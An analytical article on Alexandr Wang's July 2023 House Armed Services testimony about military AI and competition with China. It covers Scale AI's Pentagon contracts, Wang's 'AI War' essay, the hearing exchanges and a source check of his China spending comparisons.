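# Alexandr Wang's July 2023 testimony to Congress on AI, war and China

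## Scale AI, the Pentagon and Wang's 2022 essay on an "AI war"

On 18 July 2023 Alexandr Wang, the 26-year-old chief executive of the data company Scale AI, testified on military artificial intelligence before a subcommittee of the US House Armed Services Committee. The committee oversees the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War). Wang told the members that AI would dominate the next era of warfare and that the United States risked losing to China. He asked for more spending on military AI and better use of the Pentagon's data. He had made most of the argument eight months earlier in an essay, where he called the contest between the two countries "the AI War". Wang also had a commercial interest in his recommendations, because Scale was already preparing data for the Pentagon, which would need much more of that work if it followed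 his advice.

### What Scale sold

Wang dropped out of MIT at 19 and founded Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo. Image-recognition models of that time learned to spot pedestrians from thousands of pictures in which people had already marked them. Scale hired contractors around the world to do the marking and charged for the service. According to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023), some 240,000 people earned money on its labelling platform, Remotasks. Early customers included carmakers such as General Motors and Toyota. By 2023 Scale also worked for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much of its growth came from paying people to rate chatbots' answers so that developers could train the models to give answers like the higher-rated ones.

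The military had the same need, but it was more severe. It collected huge amounts of data but kept it in hundreds of separate databases, most without the common coding that would let AI software read across them, as The Cipher Brief explained in *Data is "Ammo in AI Warfare"* (2023). Before a model can learn from such data, someone has to make it "AI-ready" by gathering it, checking it for accuracy, picking out what suits the project and labeling it. Wang had a business interest in this problem, but the Pentagon also recognized it. In 2021 Jane Pinelis, then the testing chief at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), named data readiness as one of the biggest obstacles to fielding AI, as Nextgov reported in *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

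Wang named the Army, the Air Force and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) as customers at the July hearing, according to its transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). The CDAO had replaced the JAIC in 2022 and was responsible for improving the department's data and getting the rest of the Pentagon to adopt AI. Scale labelled data for these customers and was building a data system for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle. It also sold test and evaluation, which checks that a model is reliable and meets set rules before anyone deploys it.

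The newest product was Donovan, decision-support software that Scale launched in May with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Scale AI (2023) called it the first large language model on a classified US government network. Donovan takes in the data on the network, including reports, databases, satellite images, emails and PowerPoint files. A middle layer connects this material to a language model and lets staff control access and audit the model's behavior. Officers ask Donovan questions in a chat window. In Scale's demonstration, a naval officer asks for unusual ship movements over the past 48 hours, is shown one suspicious vessel, and asks for ways to take a closer look.

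It is less clear how well Donovan worked in 2023. Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* (Forbes, 2024) that, according to several unnamed sources, an Army colonel had told Scale that its launch announcement overstated the partnership. Scale had written that Donovan could cut the cycle for air tasking orders, the plans that assign aircraft to missions, from three days to hours. The sources said Donovan had no access to the corps's orders at the time. Scale stood by the announcement.

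### The $249 million

The DoD contract Scale won in 2022 had a $249 million ceiling, which Scale shared with dozens of other firms. But a Washington Post profile, which Stars and Stripes (2023) reprinted, credited the company with a $249 million contract, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) still counts the $249 million as a deal Scale received.

The JAIC had asked for offers in February 2021, seeking several suppliers of test and evaluation under "blanket purchase agreements", which set terms in advance but commit no money until an agency places an order. It announced agreements with 79 vendors. One of them, DataRobot (2022), advertised the same $249 million ceiling in a press release, and its ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian later appeared as a witness alongside Wang. According to the procurement database HigherGov, the government had committed $0 to Scale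 under its agreement, *W52P1J22A0073*, as of April 2025, more than three years after the award. Scale AI used the word "ceiling" in its January 2022 announcement but left out the other vendors, which is why Jeans and Cai called the announcement misleading.

An older contract was worth more. In September 2020 the Army Research Laboratory awarded Scale $90.9 million for work on labelled datasets, with $16.5 million committed at the start. The total reached $105.6 million by the time the contract ended in 2024, according to HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*. This is very probably the Project Maven contract that Jeans and Cai describe, since the year, length and size match. Maven is the program the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage and other military imagery. Google worked on Maven but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested. The Pentagon then needed a new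 labelling vendor and, according to Jeans and Cai's sources, asked Scale to apply. Scale was the only bidder for the Army contract.

Jeans and Cai put Scale's public government contracts from 2020 to September 2023 at $90 million, most of it from Maven, and its federal lobbying at $1.95 million. By late 2023, revenue from all customers was running at about $750 million a year. Defense was therefore a small part of the business, which gave Wang some grounds for telling the Post that Scale did not need military money. His commercial interest lay in what the Pentagon might buy later. The Pentagon did later buy more. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) describes an agreement five times the size of one from September 2025.

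### Where the idea of a race came from

Wang was joining an argument that was already five years old. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. In the plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Washington paid more attention to the goal than to the admission. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, and in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. Congress had meanwhile created a National Security Commission on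 AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. By October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, the AI race narrative (the view of AI development as a contest that one side must win) was shaping policy. Transformer, the source for much of this chronology, argues that companies promoted the narrative to win contracts and avoid regulation, but grants that some of its advocates believed it.

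Wang says a trip to China in 2018 changed his thinking. In the lobby of a facial-recognition startup, a giant screen showed the faces of arriving visitors, with names and biographical details beside those of Chinese citizens. Google was leaving Maven at about the same time. Wang told the Post that the two together looked to him like a rift that would lead to Chinese military dominance.

### The essay

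Wang published *The AI War and How to Win It* on his Substack in November 2022. It opens with the claim that the winner in AI this decade will be "economically and militarily dominant for the next 50 years". As evidence that war was already changing, Wang cited Ukraine, which had held off a much larger army with drones, AI-based targeting and Javelin anti-tank missiles. He based his predictions mostly on games. AI had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, and a new system called CICERO had just reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Wang concluded that an "AI warfighter" would out-think human commanders and that autonomous drone fleets would outfight human operators. He conceded that neither had happened yet but expected both in less than ten years.

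Wang then turned to the atomic bomb, which the United States built in Los Alamos, New Mexico. He grew up there, and his parents were physicists at the laboratory. He wrote that the bomb opened a new era of war and deterrence and helped bring about the long peace under American leadership after 1945, and that keeping that peace now depended on keeping the lead in AI.

Seven numbered "facts" about China follow:

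1. China's 2017 plan treats AI as a "historic opportunity" for "leapfrog development" of national security technology. Wang expected the United States to keep pouring money into mature weapons while China, with less to protect, skipped ahead.
2. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), spent $1.6–2.7 billion on AI in 2020 out of a budget of $178 billion. The DoD spent $0.8–1.3 billion out of $693 billion. As a share of budget Wang called this ten times as much, though his own figures give about eight.
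3. China wins many of the wargames that American planners run. One participant's verdict was that the United States "gets its ass handed to it".
4. China leads in computer vision, with the top five entries on a standard image-recognition leaderboard, and is at most a year behind in large language models.
5. China has spread disinformation in Taiwan, especially around elections, and generative AI will make this cheaper. Wang had GPT-3 write a fake news story to show how easily.
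6. Chinese startups built facial recognition to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which Wang took as a sign of how ruthlessly the state would use AI.
7. China might invade Taiwan within five years, perhaps as early as 2023, so the United States would have to fight with whatever it had by then.

The invasion is a forecast, and none took place in 2023. Wang's quotation in the first item splices together separate phrases from a broad industrial plan, making it sound like a weapons program. In DigiChina's translation, the "historic opportunity" is for the development of AI in general, and the "leapfrog development" is in the nation's overall competitiveness, with national security as one aim alongside economic and social development.

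His remedy was "AI Overmatch", an overwhelming American advantage in military AI, and he made four recommendations for achieving it. The Pentagon should build "data supremacy", because it has the largest fleet of military hardware in the world and throws away most of the data its sensors record. It should move 25% of its budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. It should fund a few AI Grand Challenges, large programs in areas such as battle planning or target recognition for missiles, since in five years it had started nothing on the scale of Maven. It should also train commanders and troops to use AI.

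The 25% is by far the boldest of these. On the 2020 budget it comes to about $173 billion a year, more than a hundred times what Wang said the DoD was spending on AI. The two sums are not quite comparable, because Wang did not define "AI-enabled", and an existing tank or aircraft with AI added would presumably count. Still, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, another military software supplier, asked for 5% when he testified to senators the following April. The first recommendation is the closest to Scale's own business, which was mainly labelling and preparing data.

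### What the argument rests on

Wang's argument depends on four claims, some better supported than others: that AI will decide wars, that the winner's lead will last for decades, that China is ahead or catching up fast, and that the main obstacle is American bureaucracy.

Wang's own wargame evidence partly undercuts his view that AI will decide wars. He wrote that AI had nothing to do with China's wins in those games, which came from its intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare, and from American ships and aircraft ill-suited to the Pacific. If such things can lose a war, AI is one factor among several. The game Diplomacy also differs greatly from a battlefield, because its rules are fixed and every player can see the whole board.

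Wang offers little support for the fifty-year lead beyond the atomic bomb, which is a poor precedent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and there were two nuclear powers for most of the long peace that Wang describes. The analogy supports the claim that a new technology can transform war, but not the claim that whoever develops it first stays ahead.

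Even people who shared Wang's worry disagreed about China's position. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND and a member of the 2021 commission, told senators in April 2023 that the United States was "currently the global leader in AI" and that this might change, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

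Wang's complaint about bureaucracy has the best support, because Pentagon officials were making it too. Jacqueline Tame, the JAIC's acting deputy director, said in 2021 that the branches of the DoD had built their systems separately and that the groundwork for using AI across the force was "not there yet". Wang also blamed the technology industry, calling it "shocking" that most American AI companies had not chosen to support national security.

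Lucy Suchman, a retired Lancaster University professor who studies military AI, objects to the reasoning as a whole. She told the Post that in an arms race, each side's arming "is justified by the other's arming of themselves", which perpetuates the cycle. Wang does not answer this objection in his essay. He treats Chinese investment as a reason for American investment without asking how Beijing would interpret a plan for overwhelming advantage.

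He was also less strict about China in business. Jeans and Cai reported that in the same autumn, Wang pushed through a pilot deal with TikTok over the objections of Scale executives who feared it would hurt the company's government work. TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, whose offices Wang had toured on the 2018 trip. Scale ended the talks within a month, and Wang said no data or money was exchanged.

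### Why Congress was listening by mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the audience for essays like Wang's grew quickly. Joe Manchin opened the April hearing in the Senate by citing the "seeming overnight success" of such systems and the 2021 commission's report as reasons to think AI would be a "game changer" for the DoD.

In the House, the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation handled the subject, under its Republican chairman Mike Gallagher and its senior Democrat Ro Khanna. At a February hearing on whether the Pentagon was ready to deter and defeat America's adversaries, the two had put a joint newspaper article into the record (House Armed Services Committee, *The Future of War*, 2023). They later questioned the first head of the CDAO, and they discussed AI with Elon Musk a week before Wang testified. According to the law firm Akin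 Gump's summary, *House Armed Services Committee Explores AI on the Battlefield* (2023), Gallagher wanted to use the July hearing to learn how far the DoD had adopted AI, what stood in the way, and how adversaries might use it. He said in his opening remarks that if the Chinese Communist Party won the AI competition, it would probably use the technology to perfect a surveillance state and export it.

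Wang was a natural choice of witness. Gallagher had known him for three years and called him a real friend, "not like fake D.C. friends", at a Scale event that June. Gallagher also chaired the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Wang had briefed twice in recent months, Semafor reported. Before Wang spoke, Khanna repeated one of his comparisons in an opening statement, saying he understood that China was spending almost ten times as much as the United States on AI, as a percentage of its military budget. It comes from the second of Wang's seven facts, and the subcommittee printed the whole essay in the hearing record.

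## What Wang told the subcommittee on 18 July 2023

Gallagher opened the hearing by banning acronyms and jargon. He wanted to explore whether AI would make war more destructive, keep more soldiers out of danger, or escape human control. Wang, the first of three witnesses, spent most of his five-minute opening statement on how to beat China.

Wang argued that the country that integrates new technology into its forces fastest and most effectively wins wars. He said the Chinese Communist Party understands what AI could do to warfare and is investing heavily in it. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he concluded that the United States risks ceding "global influence, technological leadership, and democracy" to adversaries like China if it doesn't win on AI.

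The rule concerns adopting technology rather than inventing it, so Wang's argument can hold even if American companies build the best models, provided the PLA is quicker to use them. His only evidence for the rule was the atomic bomb, and he did not explain why losing a military lead would mean losing democracy. He gave more evidence about China's intentions. He described its use of facial recognition for repression and quoted Xi Jinping on the need to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. He also said China had launched 79 large language models since 2020 and was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US government.

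### The atomic bomb and "China's Apollo Project"

Wang called the atomic bomb the technology that defined the last era of warfare. He returned to it at the end of the hearing, when Gallagher asked the witnesses how they would explain AI to his 96-year-old grandmother. Wang said that the bomb had secured American leadership after the Second World War and allowed American values to prosper, and that AI would now settle the balance of power in the same way.

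Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, doubted that AI would spread as nuclear weapons had, since only a few countries have built them and governments have worked to keep it that way. He asked what AI's spread would look like. Wang agreed that AI resembled nuclear weapons in its impact but said it was "likely to be ubiquitous". It has a use in every military activity, and anyone can download an open model such as Falcon 40B, which the United Arab Emirates had released a few months earlier. Klon Kitchen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called this "instant proliferation". If they were right, no country could keep AI to itself as the United States briefly kept the bomb. But Wang said that military AI also needs military data, which not everyone has.

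Kim then asked Haniyeh Mahmoudian, the ethicist from DataRobot, whether the world needed a treaty. Mahmoudian favored working with allies internationally. No witness discussed an agreement that would include China.

Wang made the second comparison straight after listing PLA projects, including drone swarms and radar that adapts to its targets: "AI is China's Apollo Project." His written statement cites The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China* (2023), where the wording is narrower: "state-sponsored AI research is China's Apollo Program". The article is about research labs that city governments in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had helped to set up since 2018, and it doesn't mention weapons or the PLA. According to the article, the state stepped in because China's technology companies chased short-term profit and had failed to produce anything comparable to ChatGPT.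 The aim was technological self-reliance in case globalization reversed.

Wang took a line from an article about China's attempt to catch up in basic research and applied it to a military build-up. His written statement also joins two of the article's sentences in reverse order. The Apollo comparison can support other lessons too. The Diplomat's *The AI Race* (2025) credits the American moon landing to close cooperation between NASA, universities and industry, and argues that China has now copied that approach. If that is right, the United States should worry about how it organizes research, which is quite different from Wang's five requests.

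### The five pillars

Wang kept the name "AI Overmatch" from his essay and divided the plan into five pillars. The right-hand column below lists the Scale business closest to each pillar.

| Pillar | What Wang asked for | Scale's related business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | More US spending on AI | None in particular |
| Data supremacy | A central repository for DoD data, with as much of it as possible labelled for AI | Labelling and preparing data |
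| Test and evaluation | Checks that every AI system is accurate, reliable and consistent with the DoD's ethical principles | A platform for evaluating models |
| Pathfinder projects | New programs, authorized and funded by Congress, to build AI for warfighting | Past work on Maven; Donovan |
| Training | Rapid AI training for the DoD workforce | An AI center in St. Louis |

Wang described Scale's data engine, Donovan and the company's work on the Army's robotic vehicle before he presented his plan, and Gallagher remarked that the Pentagon was a customer. But no member asked what Scale stood to gain from the plan. Wang's example for the training pillar was the weakest. He said that the St. Louis center had created more than 300 jobs, from entry-level labellers to engineers with advanced degrees, which shows that Scale was hiring but is little evidence that soldiers were learning to use AI.

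After data, test and evaluation was the area where Wang's advice would have helped Scale most directly. He told Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, that testing should be a standard part of procurement, and a rule like that would create steady demand for the service. He pointed to DEFCON, the annual hacker conference, as a sign of official support. A White House fact sheet had announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers would open their models to public evaluation there on a platform built by Scale. The event had thousands of volunteers and experts test commercial models, so it was only a partial guide to how Scale would handle military ones. In February 2024 the Pentagon's CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to develop ways of testing language models for military uses, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Scale said it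 would build the new tests into its own platform. Neither DefenseScoop's account nor Scale's connects the contract to the hearing.

Testing was also the main addition to the plan, as it was not among the four recommendations in Wang's essay. He dropped the essay's most alarming material, namely the lost wargames, the Taiwan deadline and the 25% budget target. The new version was much easier for a member of Congress to support because it named no sum and threatened no existing weapon. Wang didn't explain the changes, but ChatGPT had appeared since the essay, and Gallagher told him that ordinary Americans were worried about "uncontrolled AI". Testing let Wang answer that worry without slowing anything down. It was his answer when Gallagher asked about ethics and when Slotkin asked what kept him up at night. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, remarked that Wang kept "coming back to" it.

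In Wang's testimony, the essay's "AI Grand Challenges" became pathfinder projects, and he said that none had begun since Maven in 2017. Gallagher asked him why, and also why the Pentagon wasted its data. Wang answered only the question about data.

### The data argument

Wang spent most of his time under questioning on data. He explained that models find and reproduce patterns in the data developers give them, so the quality of the data limits the quality of the model. Commercial models had been trained on essentially no military data, he said, and would do poorly on military problems. He said American military hardware generates 22 terabytes of data a day, far more than the PLA's, and that the Pentagon could build an "insurmountable" advantage if it collected and labelled all of it.

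Wang said much of the data currently goes onto hard drives that someone later overwrites or puts in a closet. He wanted every service and program to send its data to one central repository, where people would tag and label it for training. He said the CDAO had a legal mandate to create the repository. He also said everyone in the department had to understand that "data is actually the ammunition in an AI war". Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, doubted that a new office could make this happen from above. Wang agreed that it would also depend on the person who pulls the drive off the vehicle and decides what to do with it. He told Slotkin that the work would take years.

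The 22 terabytes came up six times, always in the present tense, though the figure was six years old. Wang's written statement takes it from Defense News (2017), which covered a meeting of the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a director for defense intelligence, had given it to the board as an example of more data than the Pentagon could exploit. Schmidt replied that in business such a quantity was "not overwhelming", and Facebook had been handling more than 500 terabytes a day back in 2012. The Pentagon may well have been collecting much more by 2023, which would strengthen Wang's complaint about waste. But his claim of a lasting advantage depends on the comparison with China, and he gave no figure for the PLA.

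The same meeting suggests that the main obstacle was officials' reluctance to share data, rather than ignorance of its value. The board was already considering a central repository in 2017. Bess Dopkeen, a Pentagon analyst, told it that "everyone fights the collection and sharing of data everywhere you turn", because officials expect others to use shared data to take their money and influence. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, also on the board, worried about putting everything in one place, like the Library of Alexandria, which burned. Other members replied that the repository would be spread across encrypted commercial clouds. In 2023 Wang mostly proposed education, and it is hard to see how that would change the incentives Dopkeen described.

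Ro Khanna asked whether a surveillance state's data on its own citizens helps its army, which was the most important question for the comparison with China. Wang said it would be "of very limited help". Kitchen agreed that data from military sources would be decisive, particularly for tactical systems and weapons. This is probably the soundest part of the argument, since a model can learn little from the internet about radar returns or the view from a missile. The argument is weaker for office work like Donovan's, because a model can summarize a report that it never saw in training. Wang told Gaetz that Donovan was already in use in planning exercises.

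Wang did not think the United States was ahead yet, either. He told Khanna that the contest in AI-ready military data was "a jump ball".

### Who was winning

Kitchen spoke after Wang and was more optimistic. He divided the competition into algorithms, data and hardware. A year earlier, he said, he would have judged that the United States led in algorithms, China led in data, and the two were even in hardware. Kitchen (2023) explained in *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* that American companies designed the best chips, but factories within China's reach made most of them. He now thought that generative AI might be "moving the competition back to the American advantage". He said the United States led in the underlying science and attracted the best researchers, while export controls were restricting China's supply of advanced chips. The new models were trained largely on the open internet,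 which reduced the value of the Chinese government's access to its citizens' data, and he hoped that censorship would also spoil some of that data.

Gallagher first asked Wang what he made of this, and Wang agreed with nearly all of it. He said America had the talent, had invented ChatGPT and the technology underneath, and had Nvidia for chips and a potential lead in data. He later told William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" in language models. His remaining grounds for warning were China's higher military AI spending and its speed in putting AI to use.

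Wang used computer vision as his example of speed. He told Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, that Americans invented the original techniques, but that China then paid companies to build facial recognition, deployed it across the country, and came to dominate the international leaderboards. It's a reasonable warning against trusting an early lead. But leaderboards rank research systems, and facial recognition in city streets is a police technology, so the example shows that the Chinese state can deploy AI quickly at home, not that the PLA can do it in war.

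Wang and Kitchen differed more in mood than in what they recommended. Kitchen also wanted the United States to move fast, because he saw an opportunity that it might miss. He warned against waiting for perfect safeguards, and said that problems like the Pentagon's data had to be "managed, not solved". Unlike Wang, he also recommended limiting Chinese cloud services and putting pressure on the European Union, whose proposed AI Act he thought would make it harder for allied forces to work together. Wang called for vigilance over chips, citing reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth that year. Scale had pursued its pilot deal with ByteDance's TikTok the previous autumn.

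Keating asked whether American privacy protections put the country at a disadvantage. Wang replied that democratic values were an advantage, because China would probably "squash a lot of the technology" that it couldn't censor. His answer addressed free speech rather than privacy. The prediction also fit poorly with his opening statement, which mentioned 79 Chinese language models.

### "Team Humanity" and general intelligence

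Gaetz raised the possibility that the United States and China might share an interest, which Wang's framing excludes. Six days earlier, Elon Musk had told Gallagher and Khanna in a live Twitter conversation that China was "on Team Humanity" and would work with others on rules for AI. Gallagher answered that the Party was more on "Team Genocidal Communism". Anna Edgerton reported that Musk had warned officials in China that a digital superintelligence could take over their country, and that he admitted having "some vested interests" there.

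Gaetz asked whether Wang thought China saw an overlap of interests with the United States or saw it purely as a competitor. Wang said it would be "a stretch to say we are on the same team". China had used the last generation of AI to suppress the Uyghurs, and he expected it to use the next generation in the same way. Gaetz counted him as a member of "Team Gallagher". But Wang's answer was about the Party's morals, so it didn't address Musk's argument, which was about the Party's fears. A government can persecute its own citizens and still not want to lose control of its machines. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties on much the same basis.

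Khanna brought up another of Musk's claims, that artificial general intelligence was five or six years away. Wang called AGI "an ill-defined concept" and, when Gallagher asked for a definition, described it as AI that is generally intelligent in the way humans are. He said that current systems had trouble with basic math and that predicting dates was often a way to distract from the decisions at hand. Kitchen and Mahmoudian called Musk's timeline "aspirational". Wang's position was common in 2023, and it was convenient for him because it kept the discussion on data and testing. He later made superintelligence the center of his work.

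Khanna also asked whether some AI should require special clearance, as nuclear technology does. Wang said he wasn't sure it should. He said the Pentagon's most capable systems would learn from classified data and the existing secrecy rules would cover them. Those rules address leaks from the military's own models, but not the commercial and open models that he had just told Kim would spread to nearly everyone.

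### Mahmoudian on human control

Mahmoudian, who told Keating that "military is not my area of expertise", agreed with the other witnesses that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster. *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (2023) gives mostly undramatic examples, such as predicting when equipment will fail or spotting fatigue in soldiers before it leads to an injury. Muscle and joint injuries lead to more than ten million days of restricted duty a year in the Army.

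Wang proposed testing a system before its release, but Mahmoudian wanted rules for its whole life, from data collection to monitoring after deployment, with clear responsibility for the results. One reason is that a model that passed its tests can become obsolete as conditions change and new data stops resembling its training data. Unlike Wang, Mahmoudian also said that in lethal decisions an AI should only supply information and leave the judgment to a person, though it may choose a film for someone because a bad choice does little harm.

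Gaetz objected that human oversight would make AI harder to deploy at scale. Mahmoudian replied that a standard process could speed things up, because the Pentagon could apply it to each new system without starting over. That is plausible for paperwork, but it doesn't answer the harder objection that a person who must approve each strike is slower than a machine that needs no approval. Wang had predicted in his essay that autonomous drones would beat human operators for this reason, and nobody at the hearing compared his prediction with Mahmoudian's reply.

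### What went into the record

Before adjourning, Gallagher added three documents to the record: an article by Jared Cohen on countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing, Wang's essay, and "Why AI Will Save the World" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He read the passage from Wang's essay in which bureaucracies "glide deep into the abyss for an eternity". The appendix to the official record therefore contains the material that Wang had left out of the new plan.

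In an essay published in June, Andreessen disputed the main fears about AI, though he accepted that it would make crime easier and proposed using it for defense (Fortune, 2023). Gallagher read out the ending, where Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "we win and they lose". This position goes further than Wang's, which called for tests and guardrails as well as speed. Andreessen was also open about how well the subject of China worked on politicians. Five days after the hearing, Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reported his remark that policy discussions in Washington took a different turn once China came up.

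Two members had asked Wang to follow up in writing. Keating wanted to know how the Pentagon's faster purchasing methods could be expanded for AI, and Gaetz wanted the core principles of a testing regime. Wang replied to each with one sentence. He told Keating that Scale was "committed to working with your office". He told Gaetz that he looked forward to helping put in place a "comprehensive, risk-based, test and evaluation framework", but did not say what its principles would be.

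## The press coverage and the evidence for Wang's figures

Most news coverage presented the hearing as a warning that the United States was falling behind, and most repeated one of Wang's two spending comparisons. TIME reported that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools. Fox News (2023) also used "three times", but compared government spending, reporting that "the Chinese government is spending three times as much as the U.S. government". Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* and C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) used "ten times", which compares shares of the two military budgets. Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* (2023) quoted the shares themselves.

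None of these articles checked a figure against its source. Defense One put Wang's percentages beside a new report from Govini, a data analytics company, which made them look corroborated. But the Govini chart it described showed how little the top US defense contractors overlapped with the top US AI companies, and had no bearing on PLA spending. Defense One's headline was also gloomier than the hearing, where Wang and Kitchen agreed that the United States led in language models, talent and chips. Fox News reported Wang's reasons for thinking America still had an edge. The Washington Times (2023) left out the spending figures and focused on drone swarms and the comparison with nuclear weapons.

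Reporters were better at mentioning that Scale worked for the Pentagon, but they overstated how much it had been paid. TIME credited the company with a $249 million deal, and Gizmodo and C4ISRNET rounded this up to $250 million. C4ISRNET added that the contract "bankrolls" several projects, including the Army's robotic vehicles. The $249 million was a ceiling shared by 79 vendors. TIME came closest to connecting Wang's message with his business when it wrote that his pitch about democratic values had made him "a popular government partner". No article pointed out that a central repository of labelled data would mean more work for Scale, whose business includes labelling data.

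Walter Pincus, a columnist at The Cipher Brief, called himself "an amateur when it comes to AI" and found Wang easier to understand than other speakers. He spent much of his column on Donovan, which he likened to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also quoted Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who said the day after the hearing that the Pentagon's investments in data and AI were already "producing and delivering for the war-fighter". Wang had told Congress that most of the Pentagon's data was going to waste. Gizmodo complained that nobody at the hearing had seriously discussed whether the military should keep investing in AI weapons at all.

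### "Three times"

Wang got "three times" by dividing $14.75 billion by $5.5 billion, which gives about 2.7. But the larger number covers a whole country's market, while the smaller one covers a government.

The $14.75 billion comes from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023*, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported a forecast by the market research firm IDC. The forecast covers AI spending by banks, telecoms companies and other private buyers in China, as well as by the state. The $5.5 billion is what the Biden administration asked Congress to give federal agencies for AI in the 2024 budget. Wang's source, a list of requests compiled by the law firm Pillsbury, gives no total. The AI items on it add up to about $5.3 billion, but $730 million of that is for national laboratories and also covers projects other than AI.

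IDC's own forecasts allow a fairer comparison. Its *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023), available four months before Wang testified, attributes more than half of the world total to the United States. That share is at least $77 billion, over five times the Chinese figure. IDC also expected the Chinese market to grow more slowly than any other it covered.

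Comparing the two governments' spending is harder. IDC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) predicted that by 2026 China's local governments would spend $2.51 billion a year on AI and its central government $1.37 billion. Working backwards with IDC's growth rates gives a combined total of about $2.1 billion for 2023, well under half of the American request. This shows that most of the $14.75 billion was not government money. It doesn't prove that Washington was outspending Beijing, because IDC counts purchases of technology and presumably leaves out research grants and state investment in AI companies.

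Wang's first use of the comparison was literally accurate. He said that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI", which compares a whole country's spending with a government's, though few listeners would have noticed. Later in the same five minutes he said that "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China", which is far off according to IDC's numbers. Fox News instead described all the Chinese spending as government spending.

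Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, nearly uncovered the problem when he suggested that China's threefold lead left out private American investment and asked how the countries compared with it included. Wang agreed that private American investment was "an incredible sum", but did not say that his Chinese figure already included private spending. Instead he shifted the claim to "military implementations" of AI and said "that is where China is investing 3X more", according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. Neither number behind "three times" was a military figure. The military estimates in Wang's essay put the PLA's spending at about twice the DoD's in dollars, and the ratio reaches three only if the highest Chinese estimate is compared with the lowest American one.

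McCormick thanked him and moved on. McCormick had also made a mistake, saying that China has no private industry, but he was broadly right about American investors. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year.

### "Ten times"

The comparison of military budgets has a much better source. Wang took his dollar figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its report *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examines what the PLA was buying. The researchers started with 66,207 procurement notices that the PLA and state-owned defense companies published between April and November 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of contracts for equipment, from toilet seats to combat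 drones. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", found 523 contracts that might involve AI. The researchers excluded 180 that did not, such as orders for ordinary factory machinery, which left 343, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts.

They then used this share to estimate the PLA's annual spending on AI. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and about 41% of it, or $86 billion, went on equipment. If 1.9% of that went to AI, the PLA was spending about $1.6 billion a year on it.

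The $1.6 billion is an extrapolation, not a sum of contracts. Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price, averaging $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. The method assumes that an AI contract costs as much as the average piece of equipment, so it would overestimate spending if AI contracts were unusually small. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless call the result a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much of the spending on a new technology goes to research instead of finished equipment.

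The upper figure of $2.7 billion comes from an earlier CSET analysis, which used different documents and put spending on defense-related AI research in 2018 at no more than that amount, "and possibly much less". Wang's range for the PLA therefore combines a minimum for equipment in one year with a maximum for research in another. CSET also presented the two numbers together, but concluded only that annual spending was "in the low billions".

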